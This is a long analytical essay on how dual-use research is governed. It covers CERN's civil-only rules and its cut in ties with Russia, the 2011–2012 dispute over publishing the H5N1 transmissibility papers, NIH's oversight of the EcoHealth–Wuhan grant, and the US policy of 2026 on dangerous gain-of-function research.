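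CERN has since adopted nine principles for artificial intelligence, the last of which is that any use of AI at CERN "must be for non-military purposes only". The principles apply to everyone who uses CERN's computing facilities, including visitors, and cover tools that CERN buys or develops. But they cover only what people do at CERN. Physicists there helped write hls4ml, an open-source tool that puts neural networks on fast programmable chips so that a detector can select within about a millionth of a second which collisions to keep. An engineer elsewhere could use the same tool to recognise targets from a drone without breaking CERN's rule.

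Research and development agreements with outside institutes create another gap. When choosing partners, CERN considers their technical competence, their willingness to share costs and risks, their ability to deliver on time, the prospects for a long relationship, and the country they are in. None of these criteria concerns security or military work. If the partner owns the resulting intellectual property, CERN receives a free and permanent licence to use it for its scientific programme, but the procedure does not limit what the partner may do with it elsewhere.

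CERN has turned potential partners away because of the Convention. Ellis describes accompanying a director-general to a research group abroad. The talks were going well until the hosts mentioned that they also worked on military lasers, and the meeting ended soon afterwards. On another occasion, CERN looked into an institute that had proposed a collaboration, found that it worked on ballistic missiles, and dropped the idea. Some of CERN's partners carry out military research, but they keep it behind a fence on their campus, and only the civilian groups may work with CERN.

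A fence separates people and equipment, but it cannot stop a civilian physicist from later taking a job on the other side. Ellis acknowledges that CERN would struggle to monitor all of its roughly 12,000 outside researchers. CERN therefore relies on trust, as ITER does. It has less to lose from a breach, because it has already published most of what it knows.

### The break with Russia

Soviet and later Russian physicists worked with CERN for decades. Russia was an observer, not a member, and took part under a cooperation agreement. *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024) reports that the CERN Council, which represents the member states, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council also cancelled or suspended joint events and, according to a CERN resolution (2022), stopped giving new contracts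 of association to people from Russian and Belarusian institutes.

The experiments then had to decide how to list Russian colleagues on their papers. Some members objected to publishing alongside Russian state institutes, but the Russian physicists had helped build the detectors and had earned authorship. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), a paper by critics of the sanctions, reports that the large experiments put their publications on hold. Preprints continued to appear under the collaborations' names, so other physicists could still read the results.

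The dispute lasted about a year. The boards of the four large LHC collaborations voted on three options. *Author list in publications*, a set of slides by Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023), describes the option with the most support. Under it, physicists from Russian and Belarusian institutes sign with their names and ORCID numbers, which identify individual researchers. The phrase "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" replaces the institute's name. The journal receives the full list of institutes but does not publish it. The acknowledgements omit Russian and Belarusian funding agencies, though the agencies can ask the experiment for a certificate of their contribution.

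Belle II, a particle physics experiment in Japan, chose a simpler solution. It removed all authors' affiliations and added a note that its funders had supported a detector completed before March 2019 (Van Mechelen, 2023, *Science4Peace in difficult times*). This treated all authors alike, but readers could no longer see where any of them worked. Neither solution removed any numbers or graphs from a paper. The physicists were arguing about recognition and did not need to ask whether the physics would help the Russian army.

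In December 2023 the Council went further and decided to let the cooperation agreements lapse. They ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. CERN (2023) stated that all relations with institutions in the two countries would cease on those dates, but that Russian and Belarusian scientists with posts elsewhere could stay. A CERN spokesman estimated in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that about 90 Russians had moved to other laboratories by late 2024. CERN also lost Russia's contribution, which was about 4.5 per cent of the budget for the LHC experiments.

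CERN's five-year agreements gave the Council a lawful way to end cooperation with Russia, which ITER's members lack. The Council could withdraw only a place in the collaboration, access to the equipment, and recognition, so physicists in Moscow can still read every paper.

The Council made one exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), which is in Dubna, near Moscow, but is an international organisation with its own member states. The Soviet Union and its allies founded JINR in 1956, and it exchanged staff and equipment with CERN throughout the Cold War, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015). CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a notice for visiting scientists, confirms that the Council decided not to end the agreement with JINR and that JINR still takes part in CERN's work, although the restrictions of March 2022 remain.

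The exception is controversial because Russia hosts JINR and pays most of its budget. Supporters value it as the last formal link between CERN and physicists working in Russia. But if the aim was to avoid cooperating with the Russian state, JINR's legal status is a weak reason for treating it differently from an institute in Moscow.

### For and against civil-only clauses

CERN's ban on military work is the best-known example of a civil clause. Germany's first civil clause dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had worked on the V-2 rocket. More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have one, according to Altmann and colleagues. They write for the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists that defends civil clauses and opposes the sanctions on Russian institutes.

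They argue that military work brings secrecy, which drives away foreign partners. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and the United States. Ellis says its distance from military research played a key role in this. Another contributor, Alexander Glazov, works at DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg whose directors opened a discussion in June 2024 on whether to allow military research. He warns that such work would restrict access to the site, make it a target for spies or even for attack in a war, and betray colleagues who chose the laboratory because it was civilian.

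The claim about partners is plausible, but the break with Russia shows its limits. CERN and DESY were both committed to civilian research, but they still cut ties with Russian institutes. The clause reassured governments that CERN was not helping their enemies build weapons, but it could not make them cooperate with a country whose war they wanted to oppose.

The main objection is that research done for a civil purpose can still have harmful results. SIPRI points out that even exclusively civil research can produce goods and technology useful in weapons, and CERN's radiation-tolerant chips are a clear example. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences considers civil clauses insufficient to deal with the wider problem of dual use. It also says that some may conflict with the freedom of research in the German constitution. Jürgen Scheffran of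 Hamburg University, who supports the clauses, concedes that they cannot rule out military uses of civilian research, but argues that they make military research harder to start.

This objection shows that a civil clause is not enough, not that it is useless. The clause governs who commissions research and for what purpose, while export controls apply to a chip or a drawing according to what it can do, whatever its purpose. CERN needs both. Without the clause, it could accept military contracts whose sponsors wanted to keep the results secret, and without export controls, it could send a missile-grade chip to anyone who described the use as scientific.

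Some civil clauses are also easier to remove than others. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 banning them at its universities. In March 2026 a court there ruled that the state may prohibit civil clauses but may not force universities to work with the military. CERN's clause is much harder to remove, because every member state must accept any amendment to the Convention in writing.

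## The H5N1 papers: deciding on publication after the experiment

In 2011 two teams of influenza researchers each produced the kind of dangerous result that CERN has been able to avoid. Two governments, two journals and the World Health Organization (WHO) took nine months to decide how much of the work to make public.

Both teams worked on H5N1, a bird flu virus that doctors first identified in people in Hong Kong in 1997. By April 2012 WHO had documented 576 human cases since 2003, 339 of them fatal. The true death rate may be lower, because mild cases are easy to miss. Nearly everyone who fell ill had been in contact with infected birds. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could.

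### Two experiments without a publication plan

Working separately, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo each made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose influenza infections resemble human ones in some respects. Biologists call this gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent a new or stronger property. The results showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but not how likely this was in nature or whether the modified viruses would spread between people.

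The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, paid for both projects. Fouchier's laboratory was a subcontractor on a contract from the agency's infectious disease institute, according to Gounder's *Fauci hearing fact-check*.

Several authorities had checked the work. ECDC (2012), the EU's disease control agency, reported that a Dutch ministry had granted a permit in advance and that American specialists had inspected the laboratories in both countries. These authorities assessed whether the virus could infect staff, escape or be obtained by someone who might misuse it, but none was required to consider who should be able to read the results.

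The Dutch parliament debated this gap on 8 March 2012. According to the lower house's record of the debate, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (Tweede Kamer, 2012), the Christian Democrat Ormel complained that nobody assessed beforehand whether such research was desirable. Edith Schippers, the health minister, said that the Netherlands had no advisory board of its own and that she felt uncomfortable looking to an American one. She called the affair a kind of shared problem, because the United States had paid for the research and the Netherlands had hosted it.

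The United States had a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members include scientists, lawyers and public health experts. In 2007 the board named seven types of experiment that deserved special concern. NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing* points out that the H5N1 work fitted at least two of them. But the list was only advisory, and the US government did not require its agencies to screen their own projects for such experiments until March 2012.

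Fouchier described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The general result was therefore public before any security body had reviewed it, and the later debate was about the details.

### The request for redaction

The US government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts. In November 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing them in full. *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), by the board's acting chair, reports that members were less sure what to do instead and chose redaction by a split vote.

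Under the recommendation, which NIH announced on 20 December, the journals could publish the general conclusions but should leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board's members explained their reasoning the following month in an article reprinted, along with the official statements, in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wrote that health authorities needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals so that they could prepare, but that publishing the details might help a person, an organisation or a government cause a pandemic. They judged that this risk exceeded the benefits, and called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

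The request was also not binding. NIH had funded both projects as unclassified research, so under NSDD-189 the government could only ask. In theory, the government might have classified Kawaoka's manuscript, but editors and referees already had copies. It had even less power over the other manuscript, which was written in Rotterdam.

*Science* agreed in principle to cut Fouchier's paper, and *Nature* agreed to do the same with Kawaoka's. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals would do so only if the US government created a way to give the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than thirty other researchers also agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

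### Why nobody could share the details selectively

No system existed for giving the details only to people who needed them. NIH said in December that the government was working on one. Two months later, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to find a practical solution. The group included Fouchier and Kawaoka, journal representatives, and officials from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security.

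The group soon found that a system of selective access would be difficult to set up. Someone would have to run it and decide which laboratories qualified. The details would then have to reach public health laboratories in many countries, and every recipient would have to keep them secret. National and international laws on such transfers were complicated, and the participants saw no way to resolve these problems quickly.

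They also doubted that the removed details would stay secret. Both teams had used techniques common in biomedical research, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work them out. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University who wanted stricter oversight of such work, told Butler that many influenza researchers had already seen the papers and that restricting them would achieve little.

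The Dutch government had to issue an export licence, under strict conditions, before the experts at the Geneva meeting could see the details of Fouchier's work, according to a letter by Schippers reported in CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). A permanent system with recipients around the world might have needed a great many such licences.

The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because health authorities urgently needed the information. It favoured publishing both in full, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety.

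This is good evidence that selective sharing was impractical in February 2012, since the participants knew which laboratories would need the details, but it does not show that a system for it is impossible. The participants thought one might be necessary in future, and in March the NSABB urged the US government to build one. The board had flagged this type of experiment in 2007, so the government had already had four years to prepare.

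The Geneva meeting carries less weight on the danger of misuse. Most of the 22 participants were influenza researchers, and two had their own papers under discussion. Gerbrands, a Dutch member of parliament from the right-wing PVV, objected that the panel had few if any security experts. Schippers agreed that specialists in biosecurity and non-proliferation still had to look at the papers. David Fidler, a professor of international law, noted that the meeting had not ended the deadlock, because the American representatives still opposed full publication.

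### The claim of the countries that supplied the viruses

Both teams depended on virus samples from countries where H5N1 was infecting people and poultry. Those countries had recently fought for a share of what others made from their samples.

For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network without payment, and companies had used them to develop vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had recorded more H5N1 deaths than any other country, announced that it had stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without Indonesia's consent. In a pandemic, richer countries would probably buy up the vaccine first. Critics answered that the refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because WHO's laboratories could no longer track how the virus was changing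 there. Their concern was valid, but the refusal also forced other governments to negotiate.

The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in May 2011. It gives equal weight to two duties: countries should share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and recipients should share the benefits. Contracts turn the second duty into specific obligations. A vaccine manufacturer that receives samples must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of the vaccine it produces in a pandemic to WHO or reserving that share for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also contribute about half of its running costs. Laboratories in the network that start research with the samples should involve scientists from the country of origin and give them credit.

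The framework has no procedure for a result that seems too dangerous to publish. Seven months after its adoption, the NSABB recommended redaction, and within ten days WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine the framework. The two teams had obtained their viruses before the negotiations began, but WHO still wanted scientists to follow the new rules. ECDC said that if the Dutch team could not share its results with the people who had supplied the viruses, the restriction would implicitly threaten the framework. Schippers told parliament that without the framework, countries would stop sharing new viruses.

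A supplying country would have had good reason to feel cheated, because it would have sent a sample abroad and then had to apply to a system designed in Washington to learn what scientists had found. This objection is strongest against redaction without a means of access. A working system could have given the supplying countries access first.

Full publication did not give those countries everything they wanted either. The framework's contracts apply to physical samples, so a company that works only from a published genetic sequence may owe nothing in return. The dispute was still unresolved in May 2025, when WHO's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement but left the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex they had yet to negotiate.

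### The March 2012 reversal

The NSABB met again in private on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

Several things had changed since November. The authors had added data and explanations. The most important addition, according to an NIH official's slides (Patterson 2012, *Dual Use Research of Concern*), was that Fouchier's virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild and heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. The government had also just issued its new policy on screening research.

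The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out both sides of the vote. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because neither appeared to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The board would have to reconsider if an author added information that would make such a virus possible. The majority also expected the data to help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in circulating viruses, and feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information.

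The minority concluded that the same paper did enable misuse. In their view, Fouchier's virus appeared as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted the benefits, since wild viruses might evolve differently and health authorities were poorly equipped to detect a new strain before it spread.

It is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from the science. Charatsis could not establish how much the authors had rewritten the papers, but thought they had mostly removed certain terms and stressed the work's value. Keim told the Senate that many members left the classified briefing with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers was likely to have undesirable political consequences. Outsiders cannot check the first impression because the briefing remains secret. The second is reasonable to consider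 when disease monitoring depends on goodwill, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the papers were.

Michael Osterholm, a board member and epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, made a harsher accusation in a letter to NIH, writing that the process had been biased towards finding a way "to get out of this difficult situation". Senator Joseph Lieberman quoted the letter at an April hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). Osterholm was on the losing side, but Keim, who defended the outcome, also told the senators that the majority was clearly still troubled by the research.

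The board's members agreed that researchers and funders should identify such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. On 20 April, NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the US health secretary accepted the recommendation to publish both papers. He added that Fouchier's paper was also subject to Dutch law.

### The Dutch licence and the courts

The EU's control list included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them. Schippers had told parliament in March that Fouchier would need an export licence to publish the details outside the EU. Dutch officials had not designed the licence for this purpose. Van der Bruggen (2015) said in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a talk to biological weapons experts in Geneva, that they saw it as their only instrument.

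Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. As late as 17 April, he intended to send his revised paper to *Science* without one, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about 100,000 dollars. On 24 April, the day after officials had discussed the research with scientists and security experts in The Hague, he applied under protest. He explained in the Red Deer Advocate's *Controversial bird flu study ready to fly* that he did not want to set a precedent.

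Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, granted the licence three days later. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) quotes his reasons, which included freedom of research, health and safety, along with the NSABB's advice and the American decision to follow it. The Dutch government, which had the legal power to stop the paper, relied partly on the advice of a foreign board without that power. Fouchier said it would have been strange for the Dutch to refuse after that.

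American officials never used export controls against Kawaoka's paper. *Nature* published it online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to challenge whether the government could require a licence at all. It relied on the EU exemptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain. It argued that the team wanted to understand how the virus could spread between mammals and had used methods that other scientists had already published. The Dutch foreign ministry replied that the individual experiments had practical aims and that the results were new, even if the methods were not.

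In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It held that making H5N1 spread through the air was "a practical goal" and therefore went beyond basic research. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the judges also wanted to interpret the exemptions strictly and did not think scientists could decide for themselves whether their work was basic. They accepted that licensing could delay research, but gave more weight to preventing the spread of weapons. Erasmus had also warned that no other EU country would demand a licence in such a case, but the court dismissed this as hypothetical.

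If other courts had followed the ruling, it could have affected many papers. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on pathogens on the EU list. Most would presumably have posed little danger, but officials would have had to examine them to find out. But Fouchier pointed out that the list did not cover H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had killed 43 people in China that year. He could plan similar experiments on it without worrying about the ruling.

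In 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment for a procedural reason. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, so he had nothing to gain from winning, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether he had needed a licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the Dutch government nonetheless regarded the outcome as a vindication. Van der Bruggen was more accurate when he told the experts in Geneva that the legal basis for licensing publications remained unclear.

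### What publication gained and what it risked

Supporters of publication expected the papers mainly to improve surveillance. Laboratories that know which genetic changes help H5N1 spread between mammals can look for those changes in viruses from birds and patients, and give early warning. Laboratories now check H5N1 samples for signs of adaptation to mammals, as American scientists did when the virus spread among dairy cattle in 2024. But the virus had probably been circulating in the herds for months before anyone identified it that March, and a list of dangerous changes is of little help until someone collects and tests a sample. The minority on the NSABB had warned of this weakness in 2012.

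The benefit for vaccines is less clear. The experts in Geneva said only that the results "might aid" vaccine development. Developers choose H5N1 vaccine strains largely by how well they match the viruses in circulation, and they can do this without knowing how a virus might become able to spread through the air. The papers did give governments a reason to keep vaccine stockpiles, but the general conclusion was enough for that, and the redacted versions would have included it.

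As for fairness, the journals published everything, so nobody can say whether redaction would have led countries to withhold their viruses. Indonesia's refusal to share its viruses in 2007 suggests that the threat was real.

The main argument against publication was that someone might use the papers to make a weapon. Lieberman told the Senate hearing that a branch of al-Qaeda had called for recruits with degrees in microbiology. This showed that some terrorists were interested, but not that they had the skills. Van Gerven, a Socialist member of the Dutch parliament, cited a virologist who said that an amateur could not make such a virus in an afternoon and that the work took highly specialised equipment. No one is publicly known to have used either paper for an attack. That is mildly reassuring at best, because a state could keep a weapons programme secret, and the papers will still be available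 when the tools are cheaper and easier to use.

The NSABB also feared that publication would encourage more laboratories to work on such viruses, which would make an accident more likely. In August 2013, Fouchier and other scientists announced plans for research on H7N9, including experiments that could have made that virus more transmissible. They might have planned this work even if the H5N1 papers had not been published, because the techniques were well known and the outbreak in China gave them a strong motive.

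In the summer of 2014, American federal laboratories accidentally shipped live anthrax and a dangerous influenza strain, and staff found forgotten samples of live smallpox. None of these incidents involved the modified H5N1 viruses, but they showed that even government laboratories lose track of dangerous material. By the time the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments of this kind that October, many scientists had moved from debating what to publish to debating whether anyone should do the experiments at all. Redacting the papers could not have addressed that concern, because a virus can escape from a laboratory even if the research is never published.

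## Paying for risky pathogen research abroad

NIH paid for both H5N1 experiments, but the government's security advisers saw the results only when the manuscripts were ready. A funder can intervene much earlier. It can also influence laboratories that its country's laws don't cover, because a laboratory that takes the money accepts its conditions. These conditions usually require the laboratory to report its results, keep records and let the funder see them.

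NIH relied on such conditions when it gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The grant became notorious because the institute studies coronaviruses in the city where doctors first identified Covid-19. Scientists and governments still disagree about how the pandemic began, and the grant's paperwork does not settle the question, but it shows in unusual detail what a funder can find out about a laboratory abroad.

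### What EcoHealth had to report

NIH awarded EcoHealth Alliance the five-year grant "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence" in May 2014. EcoHealth was responsible to NIH for the whole project, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology worked under a subaward, an agreement with EcoHealth that carried the same conditions. The institute therefore reported to EcoHealth, which reported to NIH, and NIH had to send its questions to the institute through EcoHealth. The *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from HHS, the health department that oversees NIH, describes what happened over the following decade.

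The funding pause of October 2014 covered experiments that might make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. In May 2016, after reading EcoHealth's latest annual report, NIH's infectious disease institute asked whether the project included such work. EcoHealth replied that it planned to build chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different strains, to study how MERS might have arisen in bats. It thought the chimeras were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop if any grew much better than expected.

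The institute agreed that the pause did not apply, but made EcoHealth's offer a condition of the grant. If a chimera grew more than ten times as well as the strain it was built from, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIH and Wuhan's biosafety committee.

A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a general ban on dangerous work. But only the researchers could see when a virus crossed it, so NIH depended on them to report it. NIH mistakenly left the condition out of the 2017 renewal, then reworded it in 2018. The new version used wild strains as the baseline for growth and required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately, but no longer required it to stop. The health department's inspector general later found that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply.

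### The late report and the missing notebooks

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due on 30 September 2019. NIH received it on 3 August 2021, eleven days after telling EcoHealth in writing that it was overdue. NIH's reviewers then concluded that one of the experiments had possibly crossed the tenfold threshold. HHS found no evidence that EcoHealth had notified NIH of this, as the grant required.

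EcoHealth disputed both findings. It said the report was not late. Auditors confirmed that someone had started the report on NIH's online portal in July 2019, but found no evidence that EcoHealth had finished uploading it then. EcoHealth also denied that the virus had shown enhanced growth, and said it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report. NIH's experts thought the two reports more likely described different experiments. If EcoHealth was right, NIH had known of the experiment for some time and had apparently not objected.

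The original laboratory records could probably have shown which experiment it was. In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for Wuhan's notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth answered that it had no copies and had forwarded the letter to Wuhan. NIH asked again in January 2022 and EcoHealth forwarded that letter too, but NIH never received the records. American rules entitled NIH to see the records of everyone who received money under the grant, but NIH could not enforce that right in China. In August 2022 it terminated Wuhan's subaward.

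EcoHealth had also done little in advance to ensure that it would receive the information. In a letter about the subawards, NIH found that the agreements did not clearly state when reports were due or what they had to contain.

In April 2020 NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute while it looked into allegations about the origin of the pandemic, and five days later it cancelled the whole grant. After EcoHealth appealed, NIH withdrew the cancellation in July but suspended the grant, and asked EcoHealth to arrange for outside inspectors to visit the Wuhan laboratory. By the time NIH asked for the notebooks, the institute had received no money from the grant for more than a year and had little to lose by ignoring the request. But politics may have mattered more than money, since the institute stopped cooperating with EcoHealth's monitoring after the Covid-19 outbreak, when governments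 were in dispute over its records.

### The 2023 audit and the debarment

HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) faulted both NIH and EcoHealth over three NIH grants worth about 8 million dollars. EcoHealth passed on 1.8 million dollars of this to eight partners, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth sent a report late and could not produce the institute's records. NIH did not follow up on the late report for nearly two years, and it broke its own procedures when it cancelled one of the grants. It also decided, as it was entitled to, that the research did not need outside review by the health department. The auditors recommended that NIH staff refer doubtful cases for such review in future.

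The auditors did not judge the science, so the audit is not evidence of whether the disputed virus grew faster. It is stronger evidence about the paperwork, because dates and documents can be checked. The financial findings were minor by comparison. EcoHealth had charged the grants $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow, and said it had paid the money back.

Weak monitoring went beyond EcoHealth. NIH gave about $257 million directly to 224 foreign recipients in fiscal year 2022. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required* found that NIH had never received most of the audit reports that foreign recipients owed it.

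HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding in September 2023. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025). Debarment is the most severe penalty a funder can impose without going to court. It gives other recipients a strong reason to report on time, but it did not secure the notebooks.

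No contract would have allowed a New York charity to seize files from a Chinese state institute, so the penalty was arguably unfair. The inspector general accepted that oversight abroad often depends on the cooperation of the partner and its government. But EcoHealth and NIH could both have asked for copies every year while Wuhan was still cooperating. In 2023 NIH adopted a rule that foreign partners must give the main grant recipient access to copies of their notebooks and data at least once a year.

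NIH has since gone further. Under rules that took effect in September 2025, the main applicant must be American, but each foreign team receives its own linked award from NIH, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes. NIH can therefore stop a foreign laboratory's funding without cancelling everyone else's. It can also question the laboratory directly, though it still cannot make it answer.

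### American rules from 2014 to 2025

During this period, the US government replaced its rules on gain-of-function research several times. The 2014 funding pause was meant to be temporary. In December 2017 the health department allowed funding to resume by issuing a framework for reviewing proposals that were reasonably expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The framework was narrow, and NIH decided which proposals to send for review.

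In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy that combined the review of pandemic pathogens with older rules on dual-use biology. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about the risky projects.

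On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than fourteen months. In the meantime, NIH paused about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

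### What the July 2026 policy bans

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines in two parts. The research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", and it must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

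1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to drugs or other useful treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an agent that is eradicated or extinct, such as the 1918 influenza virus

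The first outcome includes creating "mirror" organisms. These microbes, which no one has yet made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear that immune systems could not fight them.

The list of experiments is almost the same as the NSABB's from 2007, but a listed experiment may now lose its funding, not just face closer scrutiny. The government has also dropped the list of regulated pathogens that limited its earlier rules. Cobb (2026), writing for a federation of scientific societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, noted that the new approach depends on the research's potential consequences. It can therefore cover any microbe or toxin capable of harming people, animals or plants.

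A second ban stops federal agencies from funding any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. It applies whatever the subject, so even a harmless study of soil bacteria is excluded. The policy names no countries, but Huxiu reports that it bars federal money for researchers in China. Unlike American export law, the ban does not cover a foreign scientist who works inside the United States. Before funding risky research in other countries with weak oversight, an agency must assess the danger and the institution's ability to manage it.

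If this rule had existed in 2014, NIH presumably could not have paid for any work in Wuhan, and it would have avoided funding a partner whose records it could not obtain. But without funding the work, NIH would also have had no right to reports on it, and the Wuhan institute did cooperate with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years. The institute could have continued its research with Chinese money, and American officials would have had to learn about it from publications or intelligence.

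### Review, audits and penalties

"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research falls between banned and ordinary research. It covers work in which experts would see a more than trivial chance of one of the seven outcomes. An agency may fund such a project only after a new independent body has reviewed it to make sure that it will not become the banned kind. The lead scientist first declares in writing whether the proposal falls into the banned or the "potential" category. If it might, the scientist and a university committee weigh its risks and benefits, and later write a plan for reducing the risks. The independent body should then make a recommendation within 90 days, "to the extent practicable", and the agency decides. In emergencies, or when a project is critical to national security, the body should finish within 30 days.

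Scientists who declare that their research is not dangerous avoid this process, so the government needs a way to catch false or mistaken declarations. Agencies have to check the declarations in every proposal they consider funding. The independent body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the negative declarations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing any.

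Research can also become dangerous after it has started. If a project may have crossed into the banned category, the scientist must stop at once and tell the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. EcoHealth's grant set the deadline only as "immediately" and applied the duty when growth exceeded a fixed threshold. The new rule has a firmer deadline, but its trigger is vaguer because scientists have to recognise the danger without a numerical threshold.

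Those who fail to recognise or report it, or who make a false declaration, may lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. An employer may also be held responsible for a violation by one of its scientists. Grant agreements will state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue a university for fraud under the False Claims Act.

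Universities that receive federal money must also report potentially dangerous work that someone else pays for. Laboratories without federal money don't have to, but the government "strongly" encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may count against them later. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping privately funded research altogether would require a new law.

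Most of this is not yet in place. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent review body, and until 17 November to issue guidance and publish a list of entities of concern. Another passage gives agencies 180 days to issue their guidance, which would be January 2027, but NIH uses the earlier date. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for guidance, and neither the list nor the review body appears to have been announced by early December. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects that NIH paused in 2025 must wait until the guidance and the review body exist.

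### Too loose or too strict?

Lipsitch, less impressed this time, said that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Both are possible because so much depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines the phrase as a substantially negative outcome for public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. It gives the example of an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, but does not state how likely such an outcome has to be.

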